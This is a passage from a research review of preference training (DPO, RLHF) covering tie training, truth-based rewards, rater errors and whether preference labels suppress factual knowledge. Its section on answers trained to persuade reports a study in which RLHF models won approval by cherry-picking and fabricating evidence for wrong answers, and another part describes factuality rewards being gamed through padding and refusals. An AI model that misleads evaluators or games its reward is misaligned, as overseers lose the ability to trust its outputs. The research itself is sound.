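Here $\ell(y)$ is length and $c$ is the weight that training has mistakenly given it. Take a tie between two answers that are equally true and equally well framed, where one is longer by one unit. Truth and framing cancel, so the difference in reward is just $c$. Averaged over the two possible labels, the loss and its slope are

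$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{tie}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(c) + \log\sigma(-c)\big], \qquad \frac{d\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{tie}}}{dc} = \tfrac{1}{2}\tanh\!\big(\tfrac{c}{2}\big)$$

Suppose $c = 1$, so the policy favors the longer answer. When the coin flip also favors the longer answer, the update raises $c$ with a force of only 0.27. When it favors the shorter one, the update lowers $c$ with a force of 0.73, so $c$ shrinks on average. The two forces are equal only at $c = 0$, where the average update is zero. The weights $a$ and $b$ don't appear in the loss, so ties don't change them directly.

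Under simplifying assumptions, Moya and colleagues bound how much of the unwanted weight survives:

$$\frac{\text{irrelevant weight with ties}}{\text{irrelevant weight without}} \;\le\; \frac{\alpha v_0}{\alpha v_0 + (1-\alpha)\,v_{\mathrm{tie}}}$$

In this formula, $\alpha$ is the share of ordinary pairs in the training data, and $v_0$ and $v_{\mathrm{tie}}$ are the mean squared differences in irrelevant features within ordinary pairs and within ties. If 30% of the pairs are ties and $v_{\mathrm{tie}}$ is five times $v_0$, at most 32% of the weight remains.

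They also prove that more data of the same kind generally won't remove the weight on irrelevant features. These features gain weight when winners have more of them on average, or when they correlate with relevant ones. If raters' choices followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly and depended only on relevant features, those two effects would cancel in the paper's equations, and enough data would bring the weight to zero. The theorem is about raters and datasets that depart from that ideal, as real ones surely do, but how much it matters depends on how far they depart.

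In the main test, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model, had to recommend one of two hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which was better, while features such as building age, lobby size and number of employees were irrelevant but almost perfectly correlated with quality in training. Ordinary DPO reached 92% accuracy on hotels similar to those in training and 64% when the correlations were reversed. With ties added to the training data, the figures were 92% and 87%. A companion post, *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, adds a control using ties whose irrelevant features differed only slightly, which reached 77% when the correlations were reversed. The control added the same amount of data, so the rest of the gain, from 77% to 87%, comes from the larger differences in the original ties.

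*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia et al., 2026), a follow-up, examines which ties are worth including. The slope above implies that a tie has no effect if the policy already gives both answers the same reward. Picking the ties with the largest reward difference worked better than picking at random. With 500 ties, accuracy on a version of the hotel task with the correlations reversed was 92.1%, against 74.6% for random picks. On a task where the preferred answers usually had more emojis in training, it was 68.4% against 59.3%. In both tasks the experimenters knew and controlled the irrelevant features. Nobody has yet shown the same benefit on natural preference data.

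Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, found that adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO lowered its performance in translation and summarization. Variants that assign an explicit probability to a tie avoided the loss. Naturally occurring ties may differ in many relevant ways as well as irrelevant ones, which would make them less suitable than the constructed pairs in the hotel task.

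For facts and framing, the method has a more basic limit. It trains a policy to ignore a feature, so it suits features that should have no influence, such as padding. Training a policy to be truthful still takes ordinary pairs like C over B. The method could even do harm. A rater who doesn't know that B is false might call B and C equally good, since both are kind. Their rewards differ by $a$, the weight on truth, and labeling the supposed tie at random would push $a$ toward zero. In the discussion below the companion post, its author accepts that tie training can't go beyond what the best available judge can recognize. It can only reduce reliance on features that fool a more careless judge.

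### Labels that depend only on truth

The rater's taste has no effect on the label if a reference answer decides it. In *Self-Memory Alignment*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated about 181,000 short factual questions in Chinese from widely read encyclopedia entries, each with a standard answer. They sampled eight answers to each training question from the model they were training, then prompted a language model to check each one against the standard answer. They paired correct answers with incorrect ones and trained the model on those pairs with DPO.

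The sampling step also suggests why this might work. Baichuan1, one of the two trained models, got many questions wrong in a single ordinary attempt but answered them correctly at least once in eight varied attempts. The answers are hard to guess, so the model probably stored many facts that it usually failed to express. Training on its own correct answers could make those facts easier to express without supplying new ones.

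Baichuan1's accuracy on test questions from separate encyclopedia entries rose from 48.2% to 58.3%. Qwen2-7B, which was trained on a smaller set, improved from 56.3% to 58.8%. Both models also improved on six other benchmarks, including tests of common misconceptions, general skills and helpfulness. On AlpacaEval, which compares answers for helpfulness, Qwen2's answers beat those of its untrained version 58% of the time, so training on truth alone didn't make the answers seem less useful.

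The choice of pairs mattered as much as the labels. When both the correct and the incorrect answers came from GPT-4, Baichuan1 scored 49.1%, barely above where it started. When the correct answers came from GPT-4 and the incorrect ones from Baichuan1 itself, accuracy fell to 5.4%. The labels in this second set still tracked truth, but they also tracked which model wrote the answer, so the policy could lower the loss by moving away from its own way of writing. Truthful labels can't keep a model accurate if a difference in style predicts them equally well. Zhang and colleagues conclude that both answers should come from the same distribution.

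A reward defined by truth can, in theory, change facts while leaving framing exactly as it was. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) proposes a reward of 1 if retrieved evidence supports everything in an answer and 0 if the answer contains an error, together with the usual KL penalty. The formula for the best possible policy, given earlier, multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. For two answers with a reward of 1, this leaves

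$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}$$

If the model was three times as likely to give the true, dismissive answer A as the true, kind answer C before training, it still is afterward. With $\beta = 0.5$, training multiplies the odds of each over the false answer B by 7.4. A developer could then improve tone with pairs of true answers, such as C preferred over A. Real training only approximates this optimum, and the argument assumes that the reward detects truth without error.

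That assumption fails often enough to matter. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, retrained five published methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and compared them on four test sets. Apart from two cases on long answers, none improved significantly on the untrained model, and two of them lost about 25 and 18 percentage points on a test of common misconceptions. The rewards had often favored something other than truth:

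- One reward included the term $S/(1+T)$, where $S$ is the number of supported claims and $T$ the number of all claims. A single true claim scores 0.5, and nine true claims score 0.9, so the formula pays for length. It also pays for true claims that don't answer the question, which turned up in 36% of the resulting biographies.
- Another gave 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for declining to answer and −1 for an error. On those terms, answering pays only when the model has more than a two-thirds chance of being right. The published model declined most questions on one hard test, and its score rose partly because the metric leaves out refusals.
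- A third method trained on very short reference answers. When asked for a biography, its model tended to reply with one word.

Not all of these are fair tests of the original methods. The reproduction of the first method in its original setup used only a tenth of the published training. The method of Zhang and colleagues wasn't among the five, and its short questions and matched pairs avoid some of these faults. But the results weaken the claim that scalar rewards are the simple option. A scalar reward for truth has to check claims, judge their relevance and treat refusals correctly, and training will optimize the model toward any mistake in these.

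### Cheap labels and unlisted faults

The practical argument for labels is that they are cheaper to collect at scale and easier to combine than written reasons. A rater can pick an answer with a click, and a majority vote can combine labels from different people. If each of five raters is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 84% of the time.

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) describes a tradeoff between how rich feedback is and how efficiently people can give it. This applies to comparisons too, which don't record how much better one answer is than another. Suppose one kind of answer is always worth 1 to a rater, and another is worth 10, but the rater overlooks its value 60% of the time and treats it as 0. Most comparisons will favor the first kind, although the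 second is worth 4 on average. Numerical ratings would preserve the size of the difference, but they take more mental effort than comparisons and vary more between raters.

Written feedback is the richest form on their list and can reduce ambiguity about what the rater wants. But it is hard to learn a reward from, because people write imprecisely and use language differently across cultures. "A bit much" might refer to an answer's length, tone or confidence, and "fine" is praise from some raters but not from others. In the experiment by Martín-Urcelay and colleagues, comments helped only when people had received advice on what to write. A mark on a false sentence leaves less to interpret than a written comment does.

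Well-designed scores save less work than they seem to, and much of the remaining work falls on developers. In the study by Wu and colleagues, raters took as long to mark errors as to compare answers, so richer scores needn't take more of their time. But Wu and colleagues acknowledge that choosing suitable error categories for a task, and training a reward model for each, takes considerable manual work.

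The main reply from those who favor written reasons is that somebody has to know in advance which aspects to score. Casper and colleagues describe the same problem with labels in general. If the options don't include what the rater has in mind, the learner will misread the choice. The answer "most people who take antibiotics for a cold soon feel better" is misleading, but it is also relevant, polite and true, so it would get full marks on a form that scored those three qualities. A rater with room to write could point out that the answer is true but makes it sound as if the antibiotics cured the cold.

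Ties avoid part of this problem, because nobody has to name the irrelevant features on which the two answers differ. But raters still have to recognize that the answers are equally good, which means weighing every quality that matters, including any missing from the form. A developer could also read a few thousand written comments, find the faults that recur, and collect scores for those. The developer would then be using the comments to design the form rather than to train the policy, and faults too rare to be included on the form would still go unscored.

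## The case that raters' reasons carry the same errors as their scores

Raters can report only the faults they notice. The rater in the antibiotics example knew that answer B was false, so either a comment or an accuracy score would have recorded that knowledge. A rater who believes B will prefer it, give it 5 out of 5 for accuracy, and write that A is wrong. If many raters hold such false beliefs, the choice between reasons and scores matters much less than advocates of either suppose.

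Written reasons might even make things worse. The label "B over A" at least leaves open what was wrong with A, whereas the comment "A is wrong, because antibiotics do clear up colds" identifies A's correct claim as the thing to change. Reasons can also persuade readers. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), machine-written arguments for and against an answer changed how plausible people and language models found it. A well-argued mistake might similarly sway a model that revises answers from raters' comments, though the experiment didn't test that.

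### What a mistaken belief does to the inferred preference

Take a rater who values truth at $a = 2$ in the two-weight reward used earlier. If Peng and colleagues ask whether this rater prefers A's accuracy or B's, the answer should be "A's" 88% of the time. Now suppose raters misjudge which answer is accurate with probability $m$. The share $P$ who say "A's", and the weight $\hat a$ that a learner infers if it takes them at their word, are

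$$P = (1-m)\,\sigma(a) + m\,\sigma(-a), \qquad \hat a = \log\frac{P}{1-P}$$

When $m$ is 20%, the inferred weight is about 1, half the true value. At 50% it is zero, and at 60% it is −0.3, which would mean that people slightly prefer false answers, even though every one of them wants the truth.

Hiring more raters makes this estimate more precise but no more accurate. Majority voting doesn't help either, because it is more reliable than a single rater only when most raters are right. If a convincing falsehood fools 60% of raters, a majority vote among five raters is right 32% of the time, and a vote among 25 is right 15% of the time.

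Accuracy ratings and preference labels are subject to the same $m$, so this argument counts against relying on scores as much as on reasons. Its strength depends on how often raters misjudge facts and on whether something about the answers biases them all in the same direction.

### Confident answers and missed errors

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had crowdworkers check 900 texts (news summaries, product descriptions and how-to instructions) for ten kinds of error, answering yes or no for each. Four language models wrote most of the texts, and the rest were reference texts from the datasets. The ten errors were harmful content, poor fluency, claims to be a person or to have abilities a chatbot lacks, repetition, refusal of a reasonable request, wrong formatting, irrelevance, factual error, misrepresentation of the request, and self-contradiction.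 A separate group gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they liked.

The error-checkers had instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. Even so, they agreed with each other least about factual errors, which take work to check, scoring 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed most about refusals, which anyone can see, scoring 0.94.

Hosking and colleagues then fitted a regression that predicts the overall score from the errors. Six of the ten kinds of error lowered the score. The kinds with no effect were the rarest, each in under 1% of texts, so the result doesn't show that people tolerate them. Refusal lowered the score most, and factual errors and misrepresentations of the request lowered it much less. The regression can't separate raters who saw an error and forgave it from raters who never saw it, so the smaller effect of factual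 errors doesn't show that raters care little about truth. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* found the same ambiguity in preference labels.

As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues included in some pairs a text that the same model had written for a different prompt. Raters marked the off-topic text below its partner over 97% of the time, as they should have. But they also marked it down for factual errors and self-contradictions, although its facts were no more likely to be wrong than those in other texts and the instructions said to judge facts regardless of the request. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a first impression that influences each separate judgment. If so, a rater who merely dislikes response A's tone could sincerely write "A is wrong", and sorting feedback into named aspects would not prevent it.

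In a second experiment, the team added a hidden instruction to the prompt telling the model to sound either authoritative or unsure. Other versions varied the complexity of the language. Crowdworkers checked 1,500 of the resulting texts, and the researchers carefully checked 300 examples themselves as a stand-in for experts.

| Style of answer | Crowdworkers found a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
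|---|---|---|
| Unsure | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No added instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Even if every error the crowdworkers marked was real, they caught at most about 57% of the errors in unsure answers, 21% in ordinary ones, and 9% in authoritative ones. The researchers had only about 60 answers in each style, so the apparent rise in true errors from 20.3% to 24.6% may well be chance. The gap between researchers and crowdworkers on the authoritative answers is far too large to be chance. Unsure answers also tended to be shorter, so they had fewer claims that could be wrong.

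Ratings of assertiveness correlated with overall quality at 0.68. It is unclear whether sounding assertive raised the quality ratings, because better answers may also sound more assured. Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command model at the same quality, but the models differ in too many other ways to attribute the difference to RLHF.

These raters ticked boxes rather than writing reasons, so the evidence bears only indirectly on written feedback. An unticked box is also less harmful than a false statement. A rater who overlooks the error in B may write only "it's friendly and clear", which leaves a learner no worse off than the label did. And a rater who had to explain in writing why B was accurate might have looked it up.

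### Answers trained to persuade

Errors are harder for raters to catch if training has made them more convincing. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this by having people judge answers from before and after RLHF. In the reading task, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on their own tests.

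The team trained the reading model twice, once with a reward model built for the task and once with one built from general chatbot preferences. The programming reward depended only on whether a program passed the two easiest tests, which resembles what the students did on their own.

| Task and reward | Approval by evaluators | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers they accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
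| Reading, task reward | up 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | up 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming | up 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed, and with the general reward it fell by 1.8 points while approval rose. The evaluators' comments suggest that the reading model won approval by picking out favorable evidence, making some up, and building consistent arguments for the wrong answer. This result should worry advocates of written reasons most, because an evaluator who accepts such an argument can copy it down as a detailed reason, including the fabricated evidence.

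Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll later examined the experiment's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026) and found that it cut each story to under 500 tokens before showing it to the policy. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check whether it was. When Fluri and colleagues re-ran the original setup with the general reward, the policy learned to answer with the same letter about 98% of the time.

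The researchers then gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read much longer texts, and let the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it fell from about 52% to 50%. The ICLR Blogposts article attributes the original result entirely to the missing text. But when its follow-up test cut the stories again and kept the newer model and the reasoning step, accuracy stayed near chance and no longer fell as the reward rose. So the full story explains the large gain, but the newer model or the reasoning step seems to have been enough to stop the decline.

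The original team replied that popular training software commonly truncates text, and that they deliberately withheld the story from the task reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source. They stand by the work as an example of unintended deception but accept that people may disagree about what counts as unintended. The published paper mentioned neither choice and presented the setup as ordinary practice, so the criticism seems right on the main point, and the experiment is poor evidence about what standard RLHF does.

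The human study is better evidence about raters. Fluri and colleagues didn't repeat it, and their findings don't change the fact that evaluators with the passage in front of them accepted far more wrong answers after the model's training than before. A reward model without the story is also a fair stand-in for a rater who can't check the answers. Once the models had access to the evidence, the replication raised accuracy by more than 20 points with an ordinary scalar reward and no written reasons. It is unknown how much of that gain came from a better-informed reward, because the policy got the full story at the same time.

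### Reasons written after the choice

Even a rater who knows the facts may not know why they chose an answer. Psychologists have long studied this through "choice blindness" experiments, in which people pick one of two faces, the experimenter secretly swaps the photographs, and most people then explain why they prefer the face they rejected. Wenbin Wu repeated the experiment with chatbot answers in *Aligning to Illusions* (2026). Fifty crowdworkers each compared 20 pairs of answers, and for four of those pairs, the page that asked for a reason showed the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen.

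Participants noticed only 9% of the 200 swaps. One had chosen an answer connecting the name "morning star" with the planet Venus, and then saw the other, which called Lucifer itself a planet. The participant praised it for giving "specific and accurate information". The written reasons as a whole are less damning than that case:

| What the reason described | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| The swap itself | 9% |
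| The answer originally chosen | 34.5% |
| The answer swapped in | 21% |
| Nothing specific, such as "Good response. I like it" | 35.5% |

Of the specific reasons given by people who did not notice the swap, 62% still fitted the original choice. These participants seem to have remembered what they liked without noticing that the text in front of them lacked it. But in a fifth of cases, people fluently justified an answer they had rejected moments before, so a specific, confident reason does not prove that its content drove the choice. The more common problem was that the reasons contained nothing a learner could use.

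The setup made mistakes easy because the page showed one answer instead of both and participants had no stake in the topic. Language models sorted the reasons, though a manual check followed. Wu suggests having raters state their criteria before they choose, which would at least rule out reasons invented afterward to fit the choice.

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) offer more encouraging evidence from ordinary annotation. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks the difference between two answers into a few describable features, such as "emphasizes sustainability" or "recommends off-the-beaten-path options". For 5,000 pairs, a language model checked whether the rater's written explanation matched any of the features on which the two answers differed, which averaged four per pair. The explanation matched at least one in 60.4% of cases,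 compared with 33.3% for randomly picked features on which the answers didn't differ.

So raters usually cite a feature that the answer really has. That feature may not be why they chose the answer, since someone who chose it for its length could truthfully mention its optimism. Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers, so the 60.4% covers only reasons about taste and values. No comparable figure exists for reasons about facts.

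What people write also depends on how a developer asks. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) compared explanations from people who ranked two answers with explanations from people who rated each answer separately. Rankers described differences, for instance that the rejected answer was "a bit unnatural". Raters mostly wrote why an answer was good, and when it was correct, they often wrote only that it followed the instruction. On short, simple questions, both groups wrote that one answer was correct and the other wasn't.

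Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, go further and argue that on contested questions many raters have no settled preference to explain, so they make one up on the spot from whatever seems relevant. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters from a dataset about harm, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of prompts. They accept that people probably have stable preferences where one answer is clearly better. Whether antibiotics cure colds is a question of fact, so this problem should affect reasons about framing more than reasons about facts.

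Part of Ghafouri and colleagues' argument supports using written reasons. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive. Each will answer consistently, so repeating the questions won't expose the difference. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend investigating how raters interpret the criteria, and reading the raters' reasons is an obvious way to do it.

### Whether writing makes raters more careful

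The main reply is that raters may judge better when they must justify their judgments. Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020), in *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, collected 10,000 judgments of how relevant web pages were to a search topic and found that asking for a rationale made the judgments more reliable. This is direct evidence that giving reasons can improve raters' labels, but relevance is easier to judge than truth because everything a rater needs is on the page. A rater can't tell from B's text alone that it is false.

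The evidence on truth is thinner. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) had crowdworkers judge the truth of statements, pick a web page as their source and write a justification. Justifications for judgments that matched the experts' were slightly more likely to include text copied from the source. But careful people may both copy more and make fewer mistakes, so requiring everyone to quote a source might not make them more careful.

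Hosking and colleagues did find that a rating form can redirect attention. Overall scores tracked errors more closely among raters who had just worked through the error list than among those who hadn't. Some of that difference is expected, because the same person marked the errors and gave the score. A rater who misses the false claim in B will give a score that is consistent with their list of errors but still wrong.

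The largest attempt to get careful reasons is HelpSteer3, a set of open datasets from the chipmaker NVIDIA. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recruited more than 7,000 annotators through two companies. Annotators needed a relevant degree for science questions, experience as a software engineer for programming questions, and fluency for questions in other languages. The requirements for general questions were lower. Three to five people judged each pair of answers. They could search the web to check facts but couldn't use a language model.

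Under the guidelines that Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) published with *HelpSteer3-Preference*, annotators rate each answer from 1 to 5 on correctness, clarity, complexity, length and overall helpfulness, and tick boxes for particular faults, such as "contains incorrect information". They also write 50 to 250 words on how helpful each answer is, without mentioning the other one, and 10 to 50 words on why they prefer one of the two. Vague statements are not allowed. When judging correctness, annotators put following the user's instructions ahead of factual accuracy. The guidelines exclude requests for medical, legal or financial advice, so the dataset probably doesn't include a patient asking whether to take antibiotics.

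The resulting preferences are very consistent, with an agreement score of 0.89 across 40,476 pairs. Reward models trained on the data scored about ten points above earlier ones on two benchmarks. Neither result can be attributed to written reasons alone, because NVIDIA also used specialists, more varied questions and stricter quality control, and had no comparison group that gave labels without reasons. An earlier version of the dataset had justifications more than twice as long and nearly the same agreement, 0.878. Words associated with correctness appear in 49.4% of the preference justifications, and in 62.4% of those for science. But those words include "complete", "missing" and "information", so many of these justifications may not be about false claims.

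The agreement score also partly reflects how Wang and colleagues cleaned the data. They kept the three judgments closest to one another for each pair and dropped pairs where even those three were far apart. From reading early feedback, they concluded that outliers tend to be mistaken, as when one annotator rates an answer slightly helpful and four rate it perfectly helpful. That is probably true for most questions, but when an answer confidently states a falsehood, the outlier could be right, since they may be the only annotator who looked the claim up.

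A second group of annotators then revised the answers according to the written feedback, including any mistakes that had survived the filter. At first, many of these annotators made the changes they themselves thought necessary. The team treated these as bad edits and used some of them as negative examples to train a model to prefer edits that follow the feedback. That makes sense when the feedback is right, but it also means editors are expected to follow feedback they know is wrong.

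A developer could guard against both problems by keeping any dissent that comes with a source, and by letting editors reject feedback that the source contradicts. HelpSteer3's written reasons don't allow this, because the guidelines tell annotators to leave out the links they used for fact-checking, so the data doesn't distinguish claims they verified from claims that merely sounded right.

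## Does training on preference labels damage factual knowledge?

Written reasons can preserve facts better than preference labels only if training on the labels damages a model's factual knowledge. Recent experiments give fairly good evidence that such training can stop a model from stating facts, at least under some conditions, but much weaker evidence that it erases them from the weights.

### Why a correct answer loses probability

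The DPO loss shows how labels could do harm. At the start of training, when every answer's score is zero, the gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

Training moves the parameters against this gradient, which raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The formula doesn't depend on whether either answer is true. An answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so the update applies to the whole text. When a rater prefers answer B, which is kind but false, to answer A, which is correct but dismissive, DPO lowers the probability of "Colds are viral" along with that of "Anyone could look this up."

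The harm should be smaller when the chosen answer is C, which makes the same claim as A in friendlier words. The update then reinforces the claim in C's wording while suppressing A's wording of it. How far these effects cancel depends on how the model represents the two wordings.

Differences in length can distort the comparison further. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) points out that DPO's score for an answer has one term per token, so longer answers can get larger scores just by having more terms. Suppose training has raised the log-probability of every token by 0.01. A chosen answer of 60 tokens then scores $0.60\beta$, while a rejected answer of 135 tokens scores $1.35\beta$ only because it is longer.

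Their remedy, SamPO, takes the length of the shorter answer, draws that many token positions at random from each answer, and adds up only those terms:

$$s_{\mathrm{SamPO}}(x,y) = \beta \sum_{t \in S_y} \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}, \qquad |S_y| = \min(T_w, T_l)$$

Here $S_y$ is the set of sampled positions, and $T_w$ and $T_l$ are the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers. In tests on three models, SamPO improved on DPO by 5% to 12% and reduced padding. But it corrects only for length, so if a true answer is rejected for its tone, training still lowers the probability of the whole answer.

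### Canceling the style signal

Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, studied the problem in models that had just learned new facts. They continued a model's pretraining on synthetic text about those facts, then built preference pairs with a reference answer (the "gold answer") as the chosen one and the model's own answer to the same question as the rejected one. Such pairs are meant to suppress the model's mistakes, but the model had already learned many of the facts, and most of its rejected answers were correct.

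In one pair, the question is how Charlie, the last man on Earth, responds to seeing the Chrysler Building. The gold answer and the model's own answer both reach option C, that its grandeur feels hollow without living people, but the gold answer takes 76 words and the model's takes 116. Ordinary DPO would lower the probability of the model's answer even though it differs only in style.

To find such pairs, Yamamoto and Kawahara had a language model, GPT-5-mini, score the factual agreement of each rejected answer from 0 to 1. For questions about a single fact, it compared the two answers. For questions about stories, it also read the source, because an answer can describe a character's motives correctly without matching the gold answer. A score below 0.5 counts as factually wrong. If $d = s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)$, the basic loss for one pair is

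$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SD}} = \begin{cases} -\log \sigma(d) & \text{if the rejected answer is wrong} \\ -\,w \log \sigma(-d) & \text{if the rejected answer is correct} \end{cases} \qquad w = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

where $p$ is the share of pairs with a wrong rejected answer. The minus sign inside the second line inverts the preference, so training now favors the model's own correct answer over the gold one. The weight $w$ makes the two groups' style effects equal and opposite.

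The paper illustrates this with five pairs, each of which pushes the model one unit toward the style of the gold answers. In two of them the rejected answer is wrong, so those two also each push the model one unit toward the right facts. Ordinary DPO therefore gives five units of style and two of fact. Here $p = 2/5$, so $w = 2/3$. Inverting the three style-only pairs with weight $w$ gives $2 - 3 \times \tfrac{2}{3} = 0$ units of style and leaves the two units of fact. Dropping those three pairs instead would leave two units of style.

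Tie training assigns random labels to pairs of equally good answers, whereas this method gives all of those pairs the label that offsets the effect of the other pairs. The offset is exact only on average, at the start of training, and if style differs in the same way in every pair. It can become less exact as training continues.

Inversion also makes the gold answers in those pairs less likely, even though they are correct too. The gold answers all ended the same way, and in early runs the model lost the ability to stop writing. Yamamoto and Kawahara fixed most of this by leaving the end-of-text marker out of the loss. They also penalized the model whenever its own correct answer became less likely than it was at the start.

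### Questions about stories

The first test used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts. Llama-3-8B-Instruct was further pretrained on 449 million tokens of synthetic text about 265 articles, then answered 4,609 questions without seeing the articles. About two thirds of the rejected answers in the preference data were correct. The table gives each method's accuracy at its best checkpoint and at the end of training.

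| Training | Best | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining only (baseline) | 56.21% | n/a |
| DPO, original learning rate | 52.77% | 47.01% |
| DPO, a quarter of that rate | 56.53% | 56.27% |
| SamPO, half the original rate | 57.32% | 57.32% |
| Style-debiased DPO, half the original rate | 59.17% | 57.98% |

The learning rate explains most of the damage from ordinary DPO on this test. At the original rate, even the style-debiased method ended at 50.56%. Some of the loss reflected formatting errors more than lost knowledge, because only 59–84% of responses in the unfiltered DPO runs followed the required answer format. With gentler training, DPO stayed near the baseline, but none of nine combinations of learning rate and filtering beat the baseline by more than 0.58 points. In the best settings, ordinary labels therefore did no lasting harm but brought no clear benefit.

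The new method's advantage is promising but not very secure. Runs with three random seeds peaked at 59.17%, 59.91% and 56.57%, an average of 58.55%. By the end of training, their average had fallen to 56.83%, barely above the baseline, and one run was below it. SamPO had only one run, so the gap between it and the new method is uncertain. Inversion still seems to matter, because accuracy peaked at only 56.13% when the researchers discarded the style-only pairs and used ordinary DPO on the rest, at half the original learning rate.

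The method made answers far longer, although its name suggests that it leaves style alone. They averaged 200 words at the best checkpoint, compared with 28 before preference training and 15 after ordinary DPO at half the original rate. In the longer answers, the model usually recalled the story before choosing an option. Calderon and colleagues found that models often recall more when they reason first, so some of the gain may come from the extra writing rather than from protecting facts. SamPO's answers shrank to two words, such as "Answer: B."

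### Facts that change over time

The second test, AToKE, covers facts that were true in different periods. For example, the footballer Brian Kidd played for Manchester United from 1967 to 1974 and for Arsenal from 1974 to 1976, and a model should give the right club for the period in question. Yamamoto and Kawahara asked four questions about each of 8,819 such cases and repeated the experiment with three models.

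| Model | Rejected answers that were correct | Accuracy before preference training | After DPO | After style-debiased DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85.2% | 0.885 | 0.738 | 0.982 |
| Qwen3-8B | 86.8% | 0.844 | 0.485 | 0.890 |
| Gemma4-E2B | 26.6% | 0.684 | 0.673 | 0.916 |

This is the clearest evidence that preference training can suppress correct answers. In Llama, ordinary DPO reduced accuracy on the newer facts from 0.892 to 0.620, but on the older ones only from 0.878 to 0.855. Gemma had far fewer correct answers among its rejected ones, and its accuracy hardly fell, as expected from the gradient. However, the share of rejected answers that were correct is only loosely related to the loss of accuracy. Qwen and Llama had nearly the same share, but Qwen lost more than twice as much accuracy.

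Gemma's accuracy rose from 0.684 before preference training to 0.916 after the new method, while its answers averaged 10 words both times, so longer answers can't explain all of the method's gains on this test. However, each result comes from a single seed, a language model marked the answers, and the main Llama comparison used the learning rate that had harmed accuracy on QuALITY. A gentler version of DPO might have done less damage.

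General benchmarks alone would not have revealed the problem. After ordinary DPO, Qwen's accuracy on AToKE fell sharply, but its average across six standard tests, including general knowledge, common sense and mathematics, rose slightly from 0.673 to 0.682. Style-debiased DPO lowered Llama's average by only 0.008 in the QuALITY experiment and 0.013 in the AToKE experiment, much less than the continued pretraining before it had. Some of this stability comes from general preference pairs that the researchers mixed into the training data.

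Yamamoto and Kawahara interpret the results as changes in what the models express, not in what they store. Ordinary DPO and the new method used the same gold answers but had opposite effects, so seeing those answers can't alone explain the gain. They also show that the ideal policy stays close to the reference when the KL penalty is strong, but applying this result to stored facts requires an assumption. They did not test whether the facts that ordinary DPO suppressed were still in the weights.

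Qwen's results complicate their interpretation. Even with the new method, Qwen got worse at questions that named a period and asked about the newer facts. When its answer went from right to wrong, the new answer belonged to a different case in the dataset 71.8% of the time. Training may have mixed up some stored associations as well as changing how the model used them.

### Gold answers and an automatic judge

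These experiments did not use human preference labels. The chosen answer came from reference material and was meant to be true, whereas human raters may choose B, which is kind but wrong. A judge that compared only A and B would find that their facts disagree and treat A, the rejected answer, as wrong. The loss would then penalize A as usual. A judge with a reliable medical source could recognize that A is correct and swap the pair, but this would also reverse the rater's preference for a kind answer.

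The extra information was a factual-agreement score. The judge also wrote a one-sentence explanation with each score, but the training loss used only the number. This result supports the view that well-designed scores can protect facts without written reasons. It doesn't show that written reasons would have done worse, because no version of the experiment trained on them. No human checked the judge's scores, so errors in them could have made some pairs train the model in the wrong direction.

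### What changes inside the model

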